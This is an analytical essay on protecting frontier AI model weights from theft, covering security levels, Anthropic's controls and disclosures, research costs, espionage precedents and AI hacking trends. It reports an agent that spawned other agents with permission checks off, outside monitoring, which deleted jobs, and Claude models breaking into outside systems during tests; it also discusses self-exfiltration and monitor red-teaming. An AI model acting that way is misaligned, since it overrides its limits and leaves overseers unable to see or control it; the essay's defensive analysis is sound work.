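Restricting access to the weights leaves fewer people to bribe or threaten. If each person with access had a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 63% with 1,000 people and about 5% with 50. A small group can still include a spy, and a state that knows who is in the group can concentrate on them.

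Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights protects against a single dishonest employee or stolen account. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, and a second person has to approve the request. The permission expires after a limited time. Two people working together can defeat this control, and so can an attacker who takes over the system that the enforcing software runs on.

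Allowlisting means that a computer runs only programs on an approved list. This blocks most malicious software that arrives from outside. It does not protect against a flaw in an approved program, or against someone with approval authority adding a bad program to the list.

Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip, which guards against someone who controls the rest of the machine. The chip can also prove cryptographically which software it is running before it receives the key to the weights. But the chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, so a skilled enough attacker with physical access might read them there.

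Isolation, or an air gap, goes further than an egress limit because the network has no connection to the outside. A remote hacker can then reach it only through a person or through equipment that someone brings in. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep its weights on such a network, and that its egress limits were a step towards one.

### Identifying a stolen copy

A forensic watermark is a hidden signature in the weights themselves. The developer changes some of the numbers very slightly, in a pattern only the developer can read, and gives each copy a different pattern. If the weights turn up elsewhere, the developer can use the pattern to identify which copy they came from. When Mistral's model leaked in 2024, a watermark could have shown which customer's copy it was.

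Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit mark in one layer of a small model, enough to record where and when the developer made that copy. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second. They then trained the model further on 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might to change its behaviour, and could still read the whole mark. They did not test whether the mark would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

A watermark is most useful against leaks and insiders who fear being identified. It cannot prevent a theft or recover the weights, and it helps only once the developer can examine the stolen file, which a state that keeps its copy secret would never allow.

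The same experiments tested two ways of making the weights harder to steal. Training the model to resist compression raised the cost of compressing it by only 3–10%. The other defence rearranged the weights at regular intervals so that pieces taken on different days would not fit together, but attackers could overcome this too.

### What the defences cost research

How much these defences hinder research depends heavily on the measure. Anthropic says that its stricter review of code changes, with Claude helping to check routine ones, did not significantly slow its engineers, though this is the company's own judgement of one of the milder measures. Isolation hinders research much more. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks that stopping a leading state would require isolated systems, stricter control of suppliers and less access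 for employees. Gupta reports her view in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, which adds that these steps could slow the development of AI models.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes how the slowdown would affect daily work. Engineers could work from offices in cities such as San Francisco instead of moving to a remote data centre, because the offices could join the isolated network over encrypted links. But those offices would have to be sealed and shielded rooms, usually without windows, where nobody could use phones or wireless devices or make video calls. A person would have to review any incoming data that the automatic checks flagged. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites could exchange large amounts of data only by disk.

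Interpretability, the part of alignment research that studies what the numbers inside a model do, would suffer more than other work. It needs direct access to the weights, so the draft confines it to the enclaves. Interpretability researchers often change a short program, run it, look at the result and change it again, but in an enclave every new version would need testing and a signature before it could run. Research that needs only the model's answers could continue outside the enclaves with far fewer restrictions.

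Outside researchers would find it hardest to take part. Under the draft, anyone without the highest clearance would need an escort at all times in the protected rooms, and the developer would log everything they did. Such rules would have made METR's 11-week study of Anthropic much harder. University researchers, who may work with several companies and expect to publish, might not be able to take part at all.

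RAND warns in its work on security governance that overly strict requirements could hold back innovation and shut out small firms. If only two or three companies could afford the security, fewer groups could study the most capable models.

### Whether the cost is worth paying

A rough calculation shows how much isolation could slow alignment research before the developer got less of it done overall. Suppose the period of controlled use would last 12 months without a theft, and isolation would lower the chance of a theft from 50% to 10%. If a theft would shorten the period by 4 months, isolation raises its expected length from 10 months to 11.6, so the developer gets more alignment research done only if isolation slows it by less than 14%. If a theft would shorten the period by 10 months, as it might with an unreleased research model, isolation raises the expected length from 7 months to 11,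 and a slowdown of up to 36% is worth accepting.

This calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, which is a reason to accept a larger slowdown. It also assumes that isolation does not change when the period would otherwise end. If the period ends when the developer's own models become too dangerous to use, and isolation slows capabilities and alignment research equally, the developer reaches that point later but with the same amount of alignment work done. If the period instead ends when a careless rival catches up, isolation does not delay the end, and the developer cannot make up the months of alignment research lost to isolation.

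The case for accepting the burden on research is therefore strongest for a developer with a long lead. Thiergart argues that isolation would matter even if Chinese companies had caught up, because two countries close to automating AI research would have strong reasons to sabotage each other's work. The same barriers would hold back a model that tried to copy itself to outside machines. She does not think that any barrier could contain superintelligence forever, but she expects strong containment to allow time to find better solutions. On this view, security is part of controlled use, because a developer cannot control a model that it cannot keep on its own machines.

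The opposing argument is that controlled use is only as valuable as the alignment research it produces. A developer that keeps its weights safe but lets only a few people study them, slowly and without outside scrutiny, could reach the end of the period of controlled use without having solved alignment. Strong security might also encourage a developer to race, if the developer no longer worried that its models would be stolen. Isolation would then slow alignment research without making the developer more cautious.

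The developer can avoid much of this conflict by isolating only the models whose theft would matter most. It could put its unreleased research model behind an air gap and let outside researchers study older models, whose theft would shorten the period of controlled use by much less. But some problems appear only in the newest model, and to study those from the inside, researchers need access to the weights that the developer has most reason to protect.

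## How well developers protect their weights now

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI protect their weights at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates but not leading states. Anthropic had already conceded in its own publications that it could not keep out the best state hackers.

### The Financial Times report

The newspaper drew on security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Daily Sabah wrote that Reuters could not verify the report and that neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions.

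Two former American officials spoke on the record. Brianna Rosen, who now directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank (United Daily News, 2026), said the companies were "not even fully" at SL3 and well below what they would need against China. Gupta reports that she wants the government to share classified threat assessments and security specialists with them. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, thought the companies could do much more on their own and should be made to.

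Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the task needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. It did not dispute the rating in the remarks Gupta reports.

Other estimates are similar. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of leading AI companies at roughly SL3, slightly above Ladish's guess from 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people know these companies' security from the inside and several of the estimates may rely on the same assessments or on each other.

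A single rating for a whole company also hides differences in how well its models are protected. An unreleased model on one isolated cluster may be much better protected than a model that runs in many data centres for millions of customers. An attacker who wants a particular model needs only the worst-guarded copy of it.

### What Anthropic says about its own security

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the company protects its most capable models under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its own tier, which is separate from RAND's similarly named SL3. ASL-3 is meant to keep the weights from cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies and most other attackers outside governments.

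Anthropic excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, and about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines by access rather than skill. The term covers any insider, including an ordinary engineer, who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

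These are the employees best placed to steal the file. RAND's SL3, by contrast, requires protection against disgruntled employees as well as criminals. A company could fully meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3, which would fit a rating of "just below".

Anthropic still puts obstacles in these insiders' way. Its report lists ten controls, including an egress limit, a second person's approval for access to the weights, and allowlisting on employees' devices. Most of the others make stolen passwords less useful:

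- Employees log in with hardware keys that work only on the genuine site, so a fake login page captures nothing useful.
- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems that contain weights.
- Accounts with special powers in the cloud have to log in again every hour.
- Sensitive operations fail if the request comes from outside approved network locations, even with a valid login.

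Anthropic also divides its network into separate parts, blocks anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter, and collects activity logs in one place, where software checks them for unusual activity.

Together these measures would make theft difficult for a criminal who had tricked an employee out of a password. They would do less to stop a state or a group of employees working together. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* reports more than 100 controls, but the number alone is little evidence of their strength.

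The second Risk Report, published in August, kept the same limits. According to the summary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could yet protect its weights against sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks. Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' defences, so its claim about them is an informed guess, though it agrees with what RAND concluded in 2024 about models connected to the internet.

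Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in the August report without identifying the six. In February it had marked only one control, approval by a second person, as partly redacted. Redacting caveats is reasonable because a published weakness would help attackers, but it keeps readers from seeing the exceptions to each control. For example, if one cluster did not require a second person's approval, a thief who knew that would target it.

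Anthropic expects protecting its weights to get harder. It is adding computing power from many providers, whose security varies. It also thinks AI is improving attackers' capabilities faster than defenders can respond. As Anthropic makes distillation and anonymous use of its models more difficult, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

The August report also disclosed a model that Anthropic plans to use only internally. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this "Model 2" scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. By Anthropic's own account, the company could not reliably stop a leading state from stealing Model 2.

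### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic's admissions about its security are more believable than its assurances because it has no obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. The admissions do partly serve its interests, since saying that nobody can stop a leading state makes its own shortfall look normal and strengthens its case for government help. But they could also put off customers and investors, and they show attackers that an attempt might work.

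Outsiders have checked very little of what Anthropic says about weight security. METR (2026) reviewed only the February report's section on the risks of automated research, not its appendix on weights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern Anthropic, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that these reports make the company more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting.

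A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This shows that outside testing can find problems the company missed. However, the test covered the monitoring of agents, not the defences around the weights.

Some of Anthropic's incidents suggest how well it might detect a theft. In one, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and automated monitoring covered none of them. One deleted a large number of jobs, and staff learned about the agents only because the jobs had disappeared. A thief would copy the weights and leave the originals in place, so staff would not have a similar sign of the theft.

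In another case, Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests, starting in April 2026, and Anthropic did not notice for about three months. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, noted in a letter that Anthropic started to review its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic says that its internal security was not a factor, because the tests ran in another company's environment. That is a fair defence of its network, but Anthropic could have reviewed the records of what the models did sooner, because they were available the whole time.

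Neither incident involved weights, which Anthropic probably watches more closely than old test records. Still, the incidents are a reason not to treat the absence of a known theft as strong evidence that none has happened. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has stolen a developer's weights, and a 50% chance that the developer would have discovered a theft. Hearing of no discovery should lower the reader's estimate only to about 11%. If the chance of discovery were 90%, the estimate should fall to about 2%.

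### What other developers have promised

AI companies publish frameworks that say what they will do as their models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every framework it compared commits the developer to securing model weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves. The developers also set conditions for halting development if their protections are not good enough. They differ in how much security they require for models that can do AI research.

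Google DeepMind gives the clearest security targets. Its 2025 framework recommends security in line with RAND's SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI development, and SL4 for one that could automate the work of its research teams. If the Financial Times is right about security at the other leading developers, even SL3 would be hard to reach.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework does not use RAND's levels. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold when it helps each of the company's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, and OpenAI then has to meet its "High" security standard. At the "Critical" threshold, which includes fully automated AI research, OpenAI said it would halt development until it had worked out what protection was sufficient. This promise is stricter than a commitment to a numbered level, provided OpenAI recognises when a model reaches the threshold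 and keeps its word.

Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for automated AI research. In August 2025 xAI aimed to protect its models from a motivated non-state attacker, a goal close in scope to ASL-3. China's DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so theft matters to it only before a model is released.

All these promises are about which attackers the companies will defend against or which security measures they will take, and none shows that the protection works. They are also voluntary, so the companies can rewrite them, as Anthropic has done repeatedly.

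### How Anthropic's promises changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. It set separate thresholds for automated AI research, and a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would require at least ASL-4 security, which was supposed to stop theft by states.

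The same version, which took effect on 14 May 2025, made clear that ASL-3 did not cover insiders with access to systems that process weights. Eight days later Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. The change removed a possible violation, but its timing does not show that Anthropic changed the policy because it could not meet the old one.

An outside critic argued in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* that the narrower promise was still too broad. The critic reads the policy as a commitment to withstand corporate spies, and doubts that the exception for insiders can cover everyone at a partner organisation who has standing access to the relevant systems. Anthropic sells Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also build their own AI models. If the exception does cover those companies' staff, Anthropic is promising much less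 than most readers would assume; otherwise, it has to be able to stop a rogue administrator in a data centre it does not own.

Version 3.0 followed in February 2026. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 tier but dropped its fixed list of controls, which the company had found too rigid. Semafor reported that Anthropic had also given up its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has a separate chapter on what the whole industry should do.

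Anthropic now sets out its plans in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It can revise the goals, but says it will try not to weaken one merely because it has failed to meet it. The company's employees, board and trust can read the full text, and the public can read a redacted version. Anthropic marked one goal as complete in April 2026 after choosing two "moonshot" research projects and starting work on them, so completing a goal does not always mean that protection has improved.

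GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, thought it was better on balance for Anthropic to admit constraints than to maintain promises it would not keep. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Under the change, Anthropic no longer has to be able to stop a state from stealing its research models before it develops them.

### What the law requires

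The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. A company that signs the code must state which attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders and outside non-state groups, but need not include leading states.

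The code also exempts a model from these security commitments if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download, so the commitments apply mainly to the newest models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure the weights of unreleased models, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Developers must report certain serious incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a spy had copied a research model might therefore not have to report it.

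In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader rule that would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. The rule would close the gap for thefts the developer discovers but not for those it misses, and it would not make theft harder.

Rosen and Neuberger both want government to do more, but they emphasise different measures. Classified warnings would help a developer that wants better security but doesn't know what to expect, while a legal requirement would help if the developer already knows what to do but finds it too expensive. The security experts cited by United Daily News blame today's weak security on cost, competition and a lack of government involvement, so both problems probably exist.

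### Progress since 2023

Anthropic's security has improved. In late 2023, VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported that the company had roughly 300 employees and a small team that handled everything from data security to guarding its buildings. Jason Clinton, who led the team, spent more time on protecting the weights than on anything else. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, also from 2023, argued that advanced AI systems needed two-party control. By May 2025, the company had introduced this control for access to its own weights.

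The largest push came in 2026. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it concluded in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its newest model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using more agents than its old controls could handle. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

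During this work, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. These are important improvements, but for almost a year after Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections, at least some clusters had allowed outgoing traffic unless a rule blocked it.

But the range of attackers that Anthropic claims to stop hardly changed between May 2025 and August 2026. On both dates, it aimed to keep its weights from non-state attackers. Better defences may have made the company more likely to succeed, or they may only have kept pace with better attackers.

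The outside estimates also suggest slow progress. If Ladish was right that most developers were between SL2 and SL3 in early 2024, and the Financial Times was right about late 2026, the two leading companies gained at most about one level in nearly three years. This comparison is rough because different people made the estimates and the levels are not evenly spaced. The harder levels remain, and OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is only 15 months after the Financial Times report.

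## What espionage cases show

Nobody has confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights, so the evidence for premise 4 must come partly from other thefts. Spies, hackers and dishonest employees have stolen chip designs, fighter jet plans, government personnel files and the design of the atomic bomb. How much these cases prove depends on how the thieves got access and whether the same methods would work on model weights.

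### Theft by employees

The best-documented theft from an AI developer is Linwei Ding's theft from Google. Ding joined the company in 2019 as a software engineer, and his work gave him access to confidential designs for its AI data centres. *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (US Department of Justice, 2024), the indictment, dates his first upload to a personal cloud account to 21 May 2022. He pasted material into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He continued until 2 May 2023.

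The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding took more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. He took no model weights. While still at Google, he discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

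Google had many of the usual defences, including two-step logins, a requirement to use recognised devices, file access limited to staff who needed it, and transfer logs for software and analysts to check. It still missed Ding's uploads for 19 months. In December 2023 it noticed a new upload within days, but Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Around 29 December, after learning that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, Google searched his network history and found the earlier uploads recorded there. By then Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

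In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts in August. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

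The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts reinstated (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. One of them, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, denies having invested in Zhisuan (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*).

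The Ding case is better evidence of how little skill an insider needs than of espionage for a state, which remains unproven. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it went undetected for a year and a half. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding was more blatant than others in such cases because he advertised the technology to investors. Google might never have had a reason to search the logs if he had been more discreet.

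Ding's lawyers argued that a wide range of Google staff and contractors could access much of the material, and that nobody had shown any commercial use of it, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury still convicted him. But if the lawyers were right about access, Google guarded these documents much less closely than a developer would guard its best model.

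Google had lost secrets to an employee before. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on its self-driving car project, took confidential files shortly before he left in 2016 to start his own company. The judge in his case called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen, according to the US Department of Justice. An email that a supplier sent to Google's car company by mistake helped expose him.

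In a similar case from the chip industry, Taiwanese prosecutors in August 2025 charged three former employees of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, with stealing details of its newest manufacturing process. One of them had moved to a company that supplies TSMC with equipment. Prosecutors said that from 2023 he had asked former colleagues for confidential material, which he photographed. TSMC discovered this through its own monitoring. Taking photographs avoids any limit on outgoing network traffic, but it would not work for a file as large as a model's weights.

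The atomic bomb is the best-known example of a closely guarded government secret that was stolen. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb, the army fenced the site, censored the mail and tried to keep each worker from learning more than the job required. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with a British team in 1944, had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. The Americans had relied on the British to vet him. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, had independently begun passing secrets to the Soviets too.

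Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who both spied at Los Alamos, offered their help to Soviet intelligence. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had read old Soviet cables. The cables also identified Hall, but the United States never charged him, and the public did not hear of him until the 1990s. Historians named a third Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

### Stolen logins, suppliers and zero-days

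Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, says that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because they believed that no customer data had been stolen and that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

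OpenAI's executives believed the hacker who breached the company was a private individual. If they were right, one person without a state's resources obtained some of the algorithmic insights of a leading AI company. No police investigation tested their belief. After the breach, Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote to the board arguing that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other foreign adversaries. The public learned of the breach 15 months after the staff did, and only because two people talked to a newspaper.

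In February 2022, Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers, broke into the chip designer Nvidia. Ladish describes the breach in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The hackers got in by deceiving people, then moved through the network without using any zero-days. They took source code, information about graphics chips, and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords, and claimed to have taken about a terabyte in total. Nvidia found out within days, and the group bragged about the theft and made public demands. The group also stole source code from Microsoft and broke into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses.

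States also use stolen logins. In May 2014, hackers whom American officials linked to China used a contractor's login to enter the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's staffing agency. By the time the agency discovered them in April 2015, they had copied records on about 22 million people, including the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. As Ladish points out, the CIA kept its own staff records elsewhere, but this did not protect its officers posing as diplomats. Their names were missing from files where a real diplomat's would have appeared, so China could identify them, and the United States had to bring many of them home.

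In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service with a stolen signing key, a short secret number that the company's servers use to confirm that a login is genuine. The key let them forge logins and read the mail of American officials, including the commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion after about a month. A government review board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft, which could not establish how the hackers had got the key. The Star reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later had to answer questions in Congress about how Chinese hackers had used the company's systems to attack federal networks.

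The F-35 fighter is the standard example of theft through suppliers. According to Ladish in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the fighter's intellectual property alone, which gave it a strong reason to protect the designs. But the design work was spread over many companies. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure ones and used that access to reach others. Press reports in 2009 put the amount of data stolen at several terabytes.

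Other thefts relied on software flaws that nobody could have fixed in time. In 2009 hackers operating from China used a zero-day in Microsoft's web browser to enter Google's network and steal intellectual property. States can now buy such attacks instead of finding the flaws themselves. Ladish describes one, sold by the Israeli company NSO Group, that took over an iPhone through a message its owner didn't have to open. NSO's customers were governments, including some that probably could not have built the attack.

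### Which security level would have been enough

RAND has not rated these thefts on its scale. The levels in the table's last column are rough estimates based on RAND's definitions and what is known about each attacker.

| Case | Main route | Time before the victim found out | Level matched to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | Employee | 19 months | SL3 |
| TSMC | Employees | Up to about two years | SL3 |
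| Atomic bomb | Employees working for a leading state | At least five years | SL5 |
| OpenAI forum | Not public | Not public | SL2 or SL3, if the hacker acted alone |
| Nvidia | Logins obtained by deception | Days | SL3 |
| US personnel records | Contractor's login | 11 months | SL4 |
| Microsoft email | Stolen signing key | About a month | SL4 |
| F-35 | Suppliers | Not public, perhaps two years | SL4 or SL5 |
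| Google in 2009 | Zero-day | Months | SL4 |

Defending against the attackers in the state cases requires SL4 or above, but they often used much simpler methods. The personnel agency did not require two-factor authentication for most of its users. This SL1 measure might have stopped an attacker who had only a contractor's password, but China could still have tried another way.

Only one of the nine thefts is known to have depended on a zero-day, a previously unknown software flaw. States may prefer easier methods when these work, in which case stricter login security and better control of suppliers would prevent more thefts than the measures at the top of RAND's scale. But zero-day attacks are also among the hardest to discover, so the public record probably undercounts them.

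If the Financial Times is right that Anthropic and OpenAI are at or just below SL3, they should have a fair chance against a group like Lapsus$, but a much smaller chance against the attackers behind the other state thefts. An employee like Ding could also be hard to stop, since Anthropic's standard doesn't cover insiders with access to the systems that process weights.

The threat of prison is another defence against insiders, but courts have used it unevenly. The engineer Chenguang Gong got 46 months for stealing technology that the US government used to detect missile launches, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Levandowski got 18 months, and President Trump pardoned him. Ding's sentence was shorter than both, though all three men might have gained a great deal if they had not been caught.

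### Secrets that stayed secret

The table lists only thefts, so it leaves out secrets that nobody stole, some of which were as valuable as any it includes. The Soviet Union got the design of the atomic bomb, but Germany did not learn how far the project had come. In August 1945 British intelligence was secretly recording ten captured German scientists at a country house in England, and several of them at first refused to believe the news about Hiroshima.

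Britain's success in reading messages from Enigma, the German cipher machine, is a similar case. Close to 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the centre of the effort, and the British public did not hear about it until 1974. German officers suspected more than once that someone was reading their messages, but each time their investigators decided that the cipher was safe. The evidence that the secret was kept from Germany is unusually good, because the Allies captured German records after the war. The Soviet Union did know, because one of its agents, John Cairncross, worked at Bletchley Park and passed on decoded messages.

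In both wartime cases, the Soviet Union had agents inside and learned the secret, while Germany had none and did not. Soviet intelligence could draw on people in Britain and America who sympathised with communism, whereas Germany had very few sympathisers there. The risk that a state will steal an AI developer's weights may likewise depend less on the state's technical skill than on whether any of the developer's staff are willing, or can be forced, to help it.

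The top-level key that secures the internet's address system is a closer parallel to isolated weights. It is kept in tamper-resistant devices, inside safes, at two sites in the United States, and several people have to be present before anyone can use it. The system has run since 2010, with occasional changes of key, and no theft has come to light. However, the keyholders need the key only a few times a year, while researchers use a model's weights all day and would get little done if several people had to gather for each use.

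A well-kept secret can still lose its value when others discover the same thing. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out how two people can communicate in code without first sharing a secret key. The agency kept this secret until 1997, but American academics had published the same idea in 1976. Similarly, even if a developer protected a research model perfectly, keeping it secret could stop mattering once an open-weight model caught up.

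### How far the cases apply to weights

The strongest historical support for premise 4 comes from cases in which leading states took secrets, by several different routes, from governments that were trying hard to keep them. The thefts also took a long time to come to light. In 1948, there was still no public sign that anyone had stolen the design of the atomic bomb from Los Alamos.

But these cases are well known because the thieves succeeded, so the number of them is weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Suppose states tried to steal 100 secrets and got 20 of them. If half the successes became public but only a tenth of the failures, people would hear of 10 successes and 8 failures, and might conclude that more than half of attempts succeed, when the true rate is 20%. The bias could also go the other way, since some successful thefts are never discovered.

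Weights also differ from most of what these thieves took. Aircraft designs and chip-making methods, like the algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied, are spread across many documents and people, and a thief can take them in small pieces. Ding's two thousand pages would be about 6 megabytes as plain text and would take six seconds to send under an egress limit of 1 megabyte per second. A one-terabyte model is about 170,000 times larger, and Ding could not have stolen it by copying text into notes.

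The large size of a weights file protects it from theft only if someone enforces a limit on how much data can leave the network. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about a terabyte from Nvidia, and the hackers who stole F-35 data reportedly took several terabytes.

A thief can gain from an incomplete set of documents. Fuchs did not need every blueprint at Los Alamos to help Soviet physicists, and Ding could pitch to investors with part of Google's designs, so even partial thefts count as successes in the past cases. A model missing a large part of its weights would probably not work, so a weight thief has to get nearly everything out before the developer notices.

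Weights should be easier to guard because they can be kept in a few places. In October 2023, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models beyond itself and its partner Microsoft. But Microsoft had just lost a signing key that was also supposed to exist in very few places. There is no evidence that the email hackers got close to accessing OpenAI's weights, and a key, unlike weights, is small enough to leave a network unnoticed. Still, the incident shows that keeping a secret in few places is not enough if one of them is badly run.

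Sceptics can also point out that thieves often needed years to use stolen designs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Fuchs described the American design, because it first had to find uranium and build reactors. China's J-35, which looks much like the F-35, first appeared in public in 2024, about 15 years after the reports of the theft. In 2023 South Korean prosecutors accused a former Samsung executive of using stolen plans to set up a chip plant in China that copied one of Samsung's, but an investor pulled out and the plant was never built.

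This objection is much weaker for weights, because the thief takes the finished product. The thief still needs chips, as the Soviet Union needed uranium, but a country with a large AI industry already has many. Most victims of past thefts had years before the thief could do much with what it stole, so those cases may be a poor guide to the harm from stolen weights.

Premise 4 also requires the theft to happen in time, and the atomic bomb is the most worrying precedent for this. Los Alamos settled on the main features of the plutonium bomb early in 1945, and Fuchs gave the Soviets a description within months. He could act that quickly because he had been a Soviet source for years and had earned his colleagues' trust before there was a design to steal. A source among an AI developer's engineers could steal model weights just as quickly.

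## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders of AI developers more

In most past thefts, spies and hackers were limited by how many skilled people they had. AI models can now do some of that work, which should make attacks cheaper and more common. The same models can also find and fix flaws in a developer's defences. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on which side AI helps more and how quickly each side can use it.

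### How fast AI is getting better at hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gives them hacking tasks and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It uses the results to estimate the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models, and that by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the faster trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were the start of a new trend.

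A quantity that doubles every 8 months grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows nearly sixfold. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used a similar method with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

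AISI's test is now too easy to measure the newest models well. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models fairly, but this limit makes the newest models look weaker than they are.

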